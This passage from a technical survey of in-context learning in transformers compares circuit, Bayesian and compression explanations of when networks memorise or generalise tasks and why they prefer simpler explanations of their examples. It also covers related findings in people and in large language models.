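Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside the network. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 1,024 symbols from $K$ Markov chains, each with ten symbols and a random transition table. Depending on $K$ and the length of training, the network made its predictions in one of four ways:

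| | Using symbol frequencies | Using pairs of neighbouring symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | G1: predicts each symbol as often as it has occurred | G2: estimates the transition table from the sequence |
| Memorising | M1: recognises a stored chain by its symbol frequencies | M2: recognises a stored chain by its pairs |

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) had already reported these four phases in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They concluded that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms with no single set of properties. In the earlier sequence *a b a b a a b a*, for example, G1 gives *b* a probability of about 0.38, its share of all the symbols, while G2 uses the fact that *b* follows *a* three times out of four.

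G2 uses the statistical induction head that Edelman and colleagues described. Gibson and colleagues reduced it to two numbers. The first, $\delta$, sets how strongly each position in the first layer attends to the position just before it. In the second layer, the attention from the last position to position $j$ is proportional to

$$e^{\beta a_j},$$

where $a_j$ is the share of $j$'s first-layer attention that falls on copies of the current symbol. When $\delta$ is large, $a_j$ is close to 1 if the current symbol came just before position $j$, and close to 0 otherwise. A large $\beta$ then concentrates the attention on the positions where $a_j$ is close to 1, which completes the induction head.

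At the start of training, both numbers are near zero, and increasing only one of them has almost no effect, so the network spends a long time in G1. It leaves because of weak regularities in the data. In a random ten-symbol chain, for instance, the chance of returning to the same symbol after two steps averages about 10.8% instead of 10%, which slightly rewards attention to the previous position. When the researchers removed this regularity by resampling the second-to-last symbol, $\delta$ grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as their theory predicted. Once both numbers are large enough, the loss drops abruptly and the network is in G2. The time it takes to reach G2 hardly depends on the number of chains.

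M2 uses a different circuit, which they call a task recognition head. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$. The second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages these vectors, and a feed-forward network combines the average with the current symbol to predict the next one:

$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n).$$

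The average $\varphi_n$ is called a task vector. The function $\lambda$ has to be non-linear, because if it were a sum of one vector for each symbol, averaging would keep only the symbol frequencies and lose the information about pairs.

The best evidence for this circuit comes from an intervention in which the researchers took the task vector from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted the next symbol according to chain B's transition table. A simple linear readout of the task vectors also recovered the probability of each stored chain better than it recovered the transition frequencies. This fits the memorising predictor, whose predictions depend on the sequence only through those probabilities and the current symbol.

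### A race between circuits and a limit on storage

Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains went from G1 straight to memorising, while those trained on more formed an induction head first. Close to 94, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Of 64 networks trained on draws from the same distribution of chains, all but a few either formed the induction head early or did not form it within 50,000 training steps.

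Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race. Suppose the network mixes the predictions of two circuits,

$$\hat\pi=\vartheta\,\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b.$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ whenever circuit $a$ gives the correct symbol a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. The gradient that improves circuit $a$ is multiplied by $\vartheta$, so an early lead speeds up that circuit's learning and slows the other's. With more chains, memorising takes longer but the induction head forms at about the same time, so above some number of chains the induction head forms first.

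They tested this by changing how fast each circuit learned. Slowing only the induction head's training roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the feed-forward network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorising, raised it about tenfold. Slowing the induction head's training didn't change the architecture or the computation in each forward pass, so a limit on what the network can represent can't explain the shift.

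A second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, does seem to come from limited storage. Between 94 and 7,000, networks that had formed an induction head later went over to memorising, and the delay grew with $K$ roughly as

$$(7000-K)^{-2}.$$

This term is 25 times as large at 6,300 chains as at 3,500, and it becomes infinite at 7,000. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, because no experiment can show that a network will never memorise. Extrapolating instead from the share of chains that the networks had memorised gave about 5,000, which is reasonably close given how indirect both methods are.

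To find the bottleneck, they built a stripped-down model that has the recognition circuit but can't form an induction head. The number of chains at which memorising stopped helping grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector. Removing one hidden layer from the network that reads the task vector cut that number by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the part that encodes the pairs barely changed it. So recognising the chain is fairly easy, and turning the task vector back into the right transition table is harder.

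The recognition circuit can also generalise. When the task vector was long enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities and the training data contained enough chains, the stripped-down model estimated those probabilities directly from the sequence. With few chains, it memorised even when the task vector was long enough.

### Why generalisation can vanish

The switch back to memorising is called transience. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, credit Singh and colleagues (2023) with discovering it. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes the original result, in which accuracy on prompts that can only be answered from their examples rose early in training and then slowly declined.

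The Markov chain networks generalise first because the generalising circuit forms faster, and with enough training they switch to memorising because the memorising circuit reaches a lower loss. A network that has memorised the 500 possible chains can identify the right one from fewer symbols than it would need to estimate 100 transition probabilities from scratch. This advantage is small but permanent. The explanation also fits the small regression networks of Raventós and colleagues. Below the threshold, the networks' predictions first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it, and they turned later when there were more tasks.

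Nguyen and Reddy studied a simpler case in which storage was not a constraint. Their prompts contained 100 items with labels of +1 or −1, followed by a copy of one of the items without its label. Their one-layer transformer could find the matching item in the prompt and copy its label, or recall the label from training. It recalled when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items, and copied when the set had far more, although its feed-forward network could memorise at least 50,000.

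Here the threshold depended entirely on how quickly the model memorised compared with how quickly it learned to copy. Memorising $K$ items took time proportional to about $K^{0.7}$, and learning to copy took time proportional to the number of examples in the prompt, $N$. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold proportional to $N^{1.43}$. The measured exponent was 1.41, which is impressively close given that the theory is based on a much simplified model.

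Their explanation for transience is different, because on this task copying and recalling can both be perfectly accurate. Once the network copies well, the loss is approximately

$$\big\langle e^{-\phi}\big\rangle\,e^{-w}+\frac{\lambda_w}{2}w^2,$$

where $w$ is the strength of the copying circuit, $\phi$ is the evidence for the correct label that the network has memorised (averaged over items), and the last term penalises a large $w$. Copying makes the factor $e^{-w}$ small, so memorising slows down a great deal but doesn't stop. As it continues, the first term shrinks, a large $w$ is no longer worth its penalty, and copying fades. Without the penalty, $w$ keeps growing and the ability to copy remains. Whether in-context learning survives long training can therefore depend on the penalty as well as on the data.

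### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same pattern without looking at circuits. They treat training itself as Bayesian inference over two hypotheses, the memorising predictor and the generalising one. The trained network's prediction is then a weighted average of the two:

$$\hat p=s\,p_{\text{mem}}+(1-s)\,p_{\text{gen}},\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

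The weight depends on the number of training steps $t$ and the number of tasks $K$ through

$$\eta=\gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(K)-\Delta C(K).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta C$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data needed to write each predictor down, and raised the compressed size to a power $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ of the induction head). The memorising predictor has to include the whole list of tasks, so its penalty grows with $K$. This preference concerns which predictor the network learns in training. (A preference for simple rules within a single prompt is a separate matter.)

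Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. The loss term grows with $t$ and eventually overtakes it, which produces transience. The switch comes at

$$t^*=\left[\frac{\Delta C(K)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(K)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the penalty at the same loss advantage would make the switch come four times later.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in each setting, across 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. In linear regression, the formula explained on average 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. It did about as well on a task of estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws, and fairly well on a classification task. Networks with wider feed-forward layers memorised more, which the formula captured through a smaller $\beta$. The fit is remarkable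 for three parameters, but it covers only prompts from the training tasks and doesn't directly measure errors on new ones.

For moderate numbers of tasks, this account and the circuit account of Gibson and colleagues agree that generalising comes first and that memorising replaces it because it fits the training tasks better. They differ near the lower threshold. The formula gives a single value of $s$ for each $K$ and $t$, so networks that differ only in their starting weights should behave alike, and those near the boundary should blend the two predictors. The networks trained on 94 chains didn't do this. Nor did the roughly 250 networks that Nguyen and Reddy trained near their threshold, on a classification task that Wurgaft and colleagues later adapted. Most of those networks either learned to copy early or never did. Slowing down one circuit also moved the threshold without changing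 the loss or the complexity of either predictor. Accounting for that with the formula requires refitting its constants. This evidence favours the race as an explanation of which predictor a network learns first.

The accounts also disagree about very long training with many tasks. According to the storage account, a network trained on more than about 7,000 chains never switches to memorising. In the trade-off account, every network eventually does, as long as memorising still has a noticeably lower loss. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, so they dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to the generalising predictor. However, in Wurgaft and colleagues' own test of the formula for $t^*$, the last two switches came later than predicted. They attribute this to the learning-rate schedule, but a storage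 limit would also delay the switches. The question is still open because a delay that grows quickly and one that becomes infinite look alike over a limited range of $K$.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, show that transience doesn't require circuits. They studied kernel regression, which has no layers to train and compares a new prompt with all the training prompts by a fixed measure of similarity. It learns the memorising predictor as a polynomial, starting with the terms of lowest degree. Products such as $y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$, where $x$ is the query, have degree three, and together they approximate ridge regression, the generalising predictor. Terms of higher degree depend on finer details of the task list and pull the prediction towards the listed tasks, so the generalising predictor is an unfinished version of the memorising one.

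Their theory also predicts that a task list should be harder to memorise if its higher-order statistics look like those of a normal distribution. They confirmed this in transformers, where removing the list's departures from normality, without changing its length, considerably delayed memorisation. So the threshold depends on more than the number of tasks. However, kernel regression gives only one solution for a given training set, so it can't explain why networks that differ only in their starting weights learn different predictors.

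### Training on part of the task space

In all these experiments, the new test tasks came from the same distribution as the listed ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of tasks out of training. Their regression tasks were weight vectors of length 1, which form the surface of a sphere. They trained only on vectors within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, a region called a cap. They drew a new vector for every prompt, so there was no list to memorise, but a network could still learn where the cap ended. They then tested it on bands all over the sphere, out to the side opposite the cap's centre.

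With caps smaller than about 120°, the ten-dimensional networks did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere. The transition moved to about 135° when the labels were noisy, and also when the task was classification. It stayed near 120° for networks with 2, 3 or 10 layers and for different input dimensions.

The Bayes predictor for a cap can't do this, because it only averages tasks within the cap. With a 120° cap, every training task has a component of at least −0.5 along the central direction, and so does every average of them. The task opposite the centre has a component of −1, so the Bayes predictor's squared error on that task is at least 0.25 however many examples it gets. The networks did better on such tasks because they hadn't learned the limits of their training distribution.

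A 120° cap, though, covers 75% of an ordinary sphere and about 94% of a ten-dimensional one, so the ten-dimensional networks were generalising only to the remaining 6%. Since the transition came at about the same angle in three dimensions, the angle seems to matter more than the share of tasks left out. Nobody has yet explained why the angle is 120°.

Learning the cap also gave the networks a lower error than ordinary least squares on tasks inside the cap, when the cap was 90° or less and there were only a few examples. Like the memorising predictor, the networks needed fewer examples because they ruled out most tasks in advance.

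Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks on finite lists of 4 to 2,048 tasks from caps of different sizes. Networks trained on few tasks failed on all new tasks, even those inside the cap. Networks trained on many tasks from a small cap succeeded on new tasks inside it, but only those trained on many tasks from a large cap succeeded on the whole sphere. At most 2,048 tasks were enough, far fewer than the threshold of Raventós and colleagues. But Goddard and colleagues counted any error below 1% of the maximum as success, and if they trained these networks like their others, each saw only 7.4 million prompts, which leaves less time to memorise.

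### People and transformers on the same task

People also switch between memory and inference depending on what they have practised. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained 530 people and small transformers on a task with a hidden rule. Each trial showed seven images and seven digits in a ring, with a copy of one image in the centre. The correct answer was the digit three steps clockwise from the matching image in the ring. Participants were not told the rule, but they got feedback after each answer. Each image had the same correct digit throughout training, so participants could either discover the rule or memorise the pairs.

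The researchers varied how often each image appeared using a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the $r$-th most common image is proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0$ all images are equally common, and with $\alpha=4$ the most common one accounts for 92% of trials. Afterwards, they tested the rule with new images, and memory with a familiar image that appeared in the centre but not in the ring. Guessing would be correct about 10% of the time.

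| Training | People, new images | People, memory | Transformers, new images | Transformers, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images equally common ($\alpha=0$) | 85.7% | 7.3% | about 100% | about 10% |
| One image dominant ($\alpha=4$) | 17.0% | 97.4% | about 10% | near 100% |

People and transformers both switched strategy at around $\alpha=1$, and very few of either learned both strategies. They may also have found the answer in similar ways. The transformers used an induction head that linked each image to the digit three steps on and then searched for the image in the centre. In a separate experiment, people viewed a blurred screen through a small movable window, and those who had trained on varied images usually went to the matching image first and then to its digit. The similarity is only partial, because the transformer links all seven images to their digits at once, while people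 look for only the digit they need.

When half the training trials were drawn evenly and half from a skewed distribution, 62% of the transformers and 34% of the people developed both strategies together. People who saw the varied images first did better on new images than people who saw the repeated ones first, and they remembered the familiar images just as well. Neither order helped the transformers, which learned the strategy that suited the first half of training and lost it as they learned the other.

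## The preference for simpler explanations of the examples

The competing tasks so far have mostly been of the same kind, such as two different slopes. Training data can also mix simple and complex kinds of task, and a complex kind can often reproduce a simple one exactly. The Markov chains described so far are of order 1, meaning that the next symbol depends only on the current one. In a chain of order 3, the next symbol can depend on the last three, but if the probabilities in its table vary only with the most recent one, it behaves just like an order-1 chain. A sequence from an order-1 chain therefore fits both descriptions. Does a transformer predict the next symbol as if the chain were of order 1 or order 3?

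The choice affects the prediction. With three symbols and a prompt of 300 tokens, each symbol occurs about 100 times, so the frequencies of what followed it are fairly reliable. But there are 27 possible runs of three symbols, and each occurs only about 11 times, so frequencies based on them are much noisier.

Deora and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on an unlabeled mix of such sequences, half from random order-1 chains and half from random order-3 chains. On new sequences, its predictions came closest to the order-1 frequencies in the prompt when the chain was order-1, and to the order-3 frequencies when it was order-3. A two-layer transformer trained on orders 1 and 2 also distinguished between its two orders. Deora and colleagues call this an in-context Occam's razor, after the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that suffices.

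### Why Bayes' rule penalises flexibility

The Bayes predictor has this preference even if its prior treats both orders equally. It compares them by their marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the sequence $X$ averaged over all the transition tables $P$ of order $s$:

$$p(X\mid s)=\int p(X\mid P)\,p(P\mid s)\,dP.$$

A flexible class of tasks can produce many different sequences, so it spreads its probability over all of them. The average probability that its tasks assign to the examples can be low even if the best task fits them perfectly.

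Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, give a case that can be calculated exactly. A hidden function maps the numbers 0 to 15 to one another. It is either a rotation, which adds a fixed number and wraps around after 15, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. There are 16 rotations and about $2\times10^{13}$ one-to-one mappings, which include the rotations. Suppose the examples are 3 → 5 and 7 → 9. The first is equally likely under both classes. Given the first, a rotation must send 7 to 9, while an arbitrary mapping does so with probability 1/15. Two such examples therefore favour rotations by 15 to 1, three by 210 to 1 and four by 2,730 to 1. Starting from equal odds, the Bayes predictor assigns 99.5% probability to a rotation after three examples.

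Transition probabilities are continuous, so here the penalty comes from precision. After $T$ observations, the values of a parameter that fit nearly as well as the best one lie in a range of width roughly $1/\sqrt T$. Only about that fraction of the prior fits well, so averaging over the prior multiplies the best likelihood by something like $1/\sqrt T$. On a log scale, each free parameter costs $\tfrac12\log T$:

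$$\log p(X\mid s)\;\approx\;\ell_s-\tfrac12\,d_s\log T,\qquad d_s=(V-1)\,V^s.$$

Here $\ell_s$ is the log-probability of the sequence under the best-fitting table of order $s$, $d_s$ is the number of free parameters and $V$ is the number of symbols. The table has a row for each of the $V^s$ possible contexts, and each row has $V-1$ free probabilities because its $V$ probabilities sum to one. With three symbols, an order-1 table has 6 parameters and an order-3 table has 54. At 300 tokens the penalties are 17 and 154 nats (units of natural logarithm), a gap of about 137 nats.

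On order-1 data, both tables fit about equally well, so the penalty determines which one is chosen. On order-3 data, the advantage in fit grows in proportion to $T$ while the penalty grows only with $\log T$, so the higher order is always chosen if the prompt is long enough. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a similar shift in ordinary training, where the amount of training data affects which feature a network favors.

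The formula is a large-sample approximation, and 300 tokens is a small sample for 54 parameters. Each order-3 row has only about 11 observations, so its penalty should use the logarithm of 11, not of 300. The order-3 table also fits chance fluctuations, which raises its likelihood and offsets part of the penalty. For a chain in which all transitions are equally likely, the exact marginal likelihoods favour order 1 by only about 12 nats on average, which still corresponds to odds of more than 100,000 to 1.

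The difference is more serious for order-3 data. Over 300 tokens, the order-3 table typically fits a random order-3 chain about 90 nats better than the order-1 table. This is less than the penalty of 137, so the formula would usually choose the wrong order. The exact calculation usually chooses the right order, and so did the transformer. The Bayesian explanation therefore still holds, but the popular approximation is too crude to predict when a network will switch to the more complex class.

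### Regression and grammars

Deora and colleagues ran a similar test on linear regression with $d$ inputs, where $d$ was 10 or 20. All the inputs mattered in half of the training tasks, and only the first $d/2$ mattered in the other half. When a prompt has more than $d/2$ examples but fewer than $d$, a task of the simpler kind has at least two perfect fits, which can disagree on the query. In a smaller case with two inputs and the single example $x=(1,1)$, $y=1$, the weights $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ both fit, but they predict 0 and 0.5 for the query $(0,1)$. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the fit that used only the first $d/2$ inputs.

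A model with $d/2$ weights can always fit $d/2$ examples. If it also fits one more, the remaining inputs almost certainly have no effect. Because the labels contain no noise, the exact Bayes predictor assigns probability 1 to the simpler class as soon as this happens. The regression experiment is therefore an easier test than the Markov chains, where the evidence builds up gradually. Training was also made easier by starting with few active inputs and adding more over time. Without this schedule, the network learned the same preference but took much longer.

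A third experiment used random grammars that build strings from pairs of letters. The simple grammars allowed only *ab* and *ba*, and the complex ones also allowed *aa* and *bb*. When the text came from a simple grammar, the transformer's predictions closely matched that grammar, even though a complex grammar could have produced the same text. The predictions were less accurate when the prompts were very short.

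### Next-token loss as a code length

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, reach a similar conclusion from data compression. An optimal code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on a symbol that it expected with probability $p$, so good predictions make short messages. Prequential coding applies this to a predictor that is still learning. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of the learner. The sender encodes the first item using the learner's initial prediction, both copies learn from that item, and the sender encodes the second item using the updated prediction. The learned model never has to be sent, because the receiver can reconstruct it. The message has length

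$$L=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}-\log_2 p(z_{t+1}\mid z_1,\dots,z_t).$$

This is the next-token loss in bits, summed over the sequence. In a transformer, the fixed weights are the learner, and the activations hold whatever model it has formed from the prompt so far.

For a coin, the add-one rule from earlier predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Four heads in a row get probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. Their product is 1/5, so the message takes 2.3 bits. The sequence heads, tails, heads, tails gets 1/30 and takes 4.9 bits, more than the 4 bits needed to send the flips without any learning. The rule can't represent alternation, so allowing for biased coins lengthens this message without improving the predictions.

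For a Bayes predictor, the product of these predictions equals the marginal likelihood, so the code length includes the same parameter penalty. While the predictor is still learning, each free parameter adds about $1/(2t)$ nats to the loss at step $t$, for a total of roughly $\tfrac12\log T$.

The next step links short codes to simple models. One way to describe a dataset $D$ is to state a model $p$ and then encode the data with it, which takes

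$$K(p)-\log_2 p(D)$$

bits. $K(p)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the model, the length of the shortest program that computes it. No general method can calculate this length, so nobody can minimise the sum directly. But a learner can have a short prequential code only if it predicts well after few examples, and Elmoznino and colleagues argue that this requires it to find models that are both accurate and simple. Training on many tasks keeps it from memorising a single dataset. They conclude that minimising next-token loss jointly minimises the error on the examples and the complexity of the model inferred from them.

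The loss exactly equals the code length, but that length does not include a description of the learner. A complete message would also have to describe the trained transformer's millions of weights. Training favours descriptions that are short for a receiver who already has those weights, and these need not be simple in themselves. A very intricate rule takes few bits to encode if the weights already contain it, as with the memorised task lists of the previous section.

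To test the role of the training objective, Elmoznino and colleagues trained the same network in two ways. One version predicted labels for new inputs, as usual, and the control predicted labels of examples it had already seen in the prompt. A narrow bottleneck stopped the control from simply copying them. On linear regression, sums of sine waves and a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the usual training gave better predictions from short prompts, and the gap was larger on the harder tasks. With long prompts, the two did equally well. On noisy straight lines and cubic curves, the control fitted the noise with high-degree polynomials, while the normally trained network inferred curves close to the true ones. (A preference for smooth, low-frequency functions is a related bias with its own mathematics.)

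The control shows that rewarding fit alone isn't enough to produce a preference for simpler explanations. It doesn't show that code length is the reason, since any objective that tests predictions on new inputs would discourage fitting noise. A comparison on sequences from hidden Markov models, in which unobserved states generate the symbols, comes closer to isolating the effect of code length. Networks trained only on the second half of each sequence did worse on short prompts than networks trained on the whole sequence. Both were trained to predict new tokens, but only the networks trained on the whole sequence had to predict the early ones, where a simple guess helps most.

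The trained networks also fell short of the ideal in several ways:

- On Mastermind with many examples, an ordinary network trained from scratch on those examples beat in-context learning, which underfitted. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that a transformer has only one forward pass to work out the rule, whereas ordinary training can continue for as long as necessary.
- The best architecture depended on the task. Of those tested, only the transformer without a bottleneck did well on Mastermind, while Mamba, a type of network that replaces attention with a running state, did better on the hidden Markov sequences.
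- GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, did worse on Mastermind than a baseline that ignored the guesses and predicted each response as often as it had occurred in the prompt.

They present the compression view as more general than the Bayesian one because it doesn't require a well-defined distribution of tasks. It can also account for why the regression networks of Raventós and colleagues generalised instead of memorising their training tasks. The networks may have lacked the capacity to store a complicated prior and learned a simpler one. This explanation is plausible, but it comes after the fact, and a Bayesian could give much the same one. When a task distribution exists, the two views agree on the ideal predictor, because the Bayes predictor has the shortest expected code.

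### Simple relative to the training distribution

If the preference comes from the training distribution, it should disappear when the training data contains no simple tasks. Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-3 chains, and the transformers still used order-3 frequencies when given order-1 sequences. A regression network trained only on tasks with $d$ active inputs also kept using the full least-squares fit when half the inputs had no effect. In both cases, the architecture alone did not produce a preference for the simpler class.

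The training mixture has a fairly small effect as long as it includes both classes. If only 10% of the training sequences are of order 1, the prior odds penalize that order by $\log 9\approx2.2$ nats, which is small compared with its 12-nat advantage from the exact calculation. At one sequence in a million, the penalty would be 13.8 nats, roughly canceling the advantage. In the experiments, networks trained on 10% order-1 sequences still learned to use order-1 frequencies on those sequences.

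At the other end of the range, the networks departed from the Bayesian account. As the share of order-1 sequences rose towards 90%, the networks had more trouble learning the order-3 statistics and tended to use order-1 frequencies for every sequence. The prior can't explain this, because it handicaps the order-3 explanation by only 2.2 nats. Larger batches, which put more order-3 sequences into each training step, made the order-3 statistics easier to learn, so the excessive simplicity came from incomplete learning.

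Model size had a similar effect. A network with only 30 numbers per token vector learned the order-1 statistics but never the order-3 ones, while wider networks learned both, and sooner. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, needed far more capacity than transformers to distinguish the two orders. A network that always gives the simple answer may therefore be too small to give the more complex one. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), however, found that a larger time series forecasting model preferred simple continuations more consistently than smaller ones did.

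Feder and Urbanke (2026) give the clearest evidence that simplicity is relative to the training distribution in *Learning Source Structure*. They trained transformers on sequences with 64 labels, each standing for a pair of symbols from two alphabets of eight. Each half of the pair followed its own Markov chain. A predictor that uses this structure has to learn only 112 free probabilities, while an ordinary order-1 table for 64 labels has 4,032. They then shuffled the labels at test time. The sequences were still about as simple in absolute terms, since the new labelling can be described in at most 296 bits. But the labels no longer matched the pairs the network had learned, and after 1,024 tokens it was still losing 2.31 bits per token more than a predictor given the true source. The Bayes predictor for the training distribution lost almost the same amount, 2.30 bits. At that rate, the network's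 excess loss grows by 296 bits, enough to describe the new labelling, about every 130 tokens.

In a version with 16 labels, where the labelling changed with every training sequence, networks could learn to look for the hidden pairs. After 1,024 tokens, a predictor that ignored the pairs lost 0.124 bits per token, and two-layer networks did slightly worse. Eight-layer networks with more training lost 0.040 bits, close to the Bayes predictor's 0.038. Training on many labellings had made structure that was useless to the first network a simple explanation for the second.

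### Blending long and short contexts

The same account doesn't explain one of Deora and colleagues' results. They tested networks trained on chains of orders 1 and 3 on sequences of orders 2 and 4. On order 4, the networks used order-3 frequencies, the most complex they had learned. The Bayes predictor for the training mix should also use order-3 frequencies on order 2, because an order-3 model can represent any order-2 chain and an order-1 model can't. The networks avoided order-1 frequencies, but their predictions were about as close to order-2 frequencies as to order-3 ones, even though order 2 had never occurred in training.

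D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, describe a mechanism that could produce such a mixture. The induction heads they study compare the last $k$ symbols with earlier stretches of the sequence, and a partial match also counts. The weight on what followed an earlier stretch is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i\in M}\beta_i\Big),$$

where $M$ is the set of positions that match and $\beta_i$ is the importance of position $i$. Take $k=2$ and $\beta_1=\beta_2=2$, so that a full match has weight $e^4\approx55$ and a match in one position $e^2\approx7.4$. If there is one full match, followed by *b*, and ten half matches, followed by *c*, then *b* gets a probability of 0.42 and *c* gets 0.58. With ten full matches instead of one, *b* gets 0.88. The head relies on shorter contexts while long ones are rare and shifts to the long ones as they accumulate.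 It doesn't need to work out which order generated the sequence.

The trained networks smoothed their estimates differently depending on the training chains. When the rows of the transition table were unrelated, networks with a marker at the start of the sequence used it to add constant counts, as in the add-one rule. When contexts with the same ending had similar rows, they also relied on partial matches. D'Angelo and colleagues did not analyse the networks trained on orders 1 and 3, so this is only a possible explanation of the order-2 result.

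### Simple rules that networks fail to find

A network can be unable to learn a class of tasks even if the class is small and common in training. Dalal and colleagues trained a network of 2.8 million parameters on a mix of arbitrary one-to-one mappings and simpler mappings that swap numbers in pairs, so that 3 → 9 implies 9 → 3. The probability it gave to the swap class differed from the Bayes predictor's by only 0.004 on average, even when the symbols changed their meaning with every prompt. An attention head can detect a swap by checking whether the current input has already occurred as an output.

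Rotations were harder. The network recognised them when each symbol always stood for the same number, but not when the meanings changed with every prompt and were given in a header. Making the network 112 times larger didn't help. The network failed to recognise rules of the form $y=ax+b$ modulo 17 even with fixed symbols. There are only 272 such rules, compared with more than $10^{14}$ one-to-one mappings of 17 numbers, so the Bayes predictor becomes confident after a few examples. The network's probability for the simpler class was off by 0.87 on average, and a network of 25 million parameters did no better. Dalal and colleagues did not try the longer training or the gradual schedule that had helped with rotations, so the rules may still be learnable. But the number of rules in a class, which determines the Bayesian penalty, doesn't determine how hard they are for a network to detect.

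### Tests on language models

For language models, nobody knows how common simple and complex rules were in training. Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4, released in 2023, strings of five to seven bits whose labels fitted two rules: copy the first bit, or take the majority of three chosen bits. On a query where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 mostly followed the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, it agreed more often with the majority. This looks like Occam's razor, but copying the first item may also be the more familiar rule, and the first bit has a conspicuous position. The experiment can't separate these explanations. (Ambiguous examples in ordinary language raise the same problem.)

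Dalal and colleagues tried the number-swapping task on five newer models. As examples accumulated, the models moved towards the swapping rule, but their implied probabilities differed from the Bayes predictor's by 0.18 on average for GPT-4o and by 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These differences are hard to interpret because the Bayes predictor assumed that half of the mappings were swaps, while the prompt specified only that the mapping was one-to-one. A model with a different prior would score badly even if it updated perfectly. When asked to reason step by step, three of the models gave the right answer only 6% to 9% of the time, which is about chance. Yet when GPT-4o predicted the next token directly, it gave the correct number a probability of 98.7% where the evidence was strong, so it could apply the rule in prediction without stating it.

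Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, asked models to state explanations outright. Their puzzles describe a tree of invented categories with some facts missing, and the model has to propose the missing facts. To use real categories, if rats and squirrels are both observed to be mammals, the single rule that all rodents are mammals explains both observations, while separate rules for rats and squirrels are valid but less simple. The seven models, which included GPT-5.4 and o3, generally found the simplest explanation in more than 80% of the easiest puzzles, those with a shallow tree and one missing fact. With deeper trees and several missing facts, they often gave explanations that covered all the observations but weren't the simplest. Including solved puzzles in the prompt helped only moderately.

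## Smoothness of the functions models infer from examples

Functions that fit the same examples can differ in how quickly they vary between those examples. If the labels at inputs 0, 5 and 10 are 0, 1 and 0, a single hump fits, and so does a curve that oscillates many times between the points. A preference for the hump is a smoothness bias, also called a low-frequency bias because a smooth curve, written as a sum of waves, consists mostly of slow ones. The Bayesian penalty on complexity can produce this preference when smooth functions are common in training. Attention might also produce it directly, because it computes averages, which flatten rapid variation.

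### Words on a hidden graph

The evidence for a direct effect of attention comes from a task in Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*). They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a 4×4 grid and took a random walk, moving to a neighbouring word at each step. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, only the resulting list of words. A prediction was correct if it was any neighbour of the last word. The model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then, after enough context, much faster.

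The researchers also examined the model's representations, the vectors it computes for each word. They averaged each of the 16 words' vectors over its recent occurrences in a late layer, then plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which they varied most. The points showed no order with a short prompt but formed the grid with a long one, although the model had never seen the grid. Rings and hexagonal lattices gave similar results. One ring had "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. Their representations were close together in layer 6, as their similar meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26.

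Strong associations from training were harder to displace. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a shuffled order around a ring, the first two components still showed the normal order, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions still followed the shuffled order once the prompt was long enough.

To measure how well the representations matched a graph, they used its Dirichlet energy,

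$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues therefore suggested that the model implicitly minimises this energy. But giving all the words the same vector would reduce the energy to zero, and the model doesn't do that.

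### Why averaging favours slow patterns

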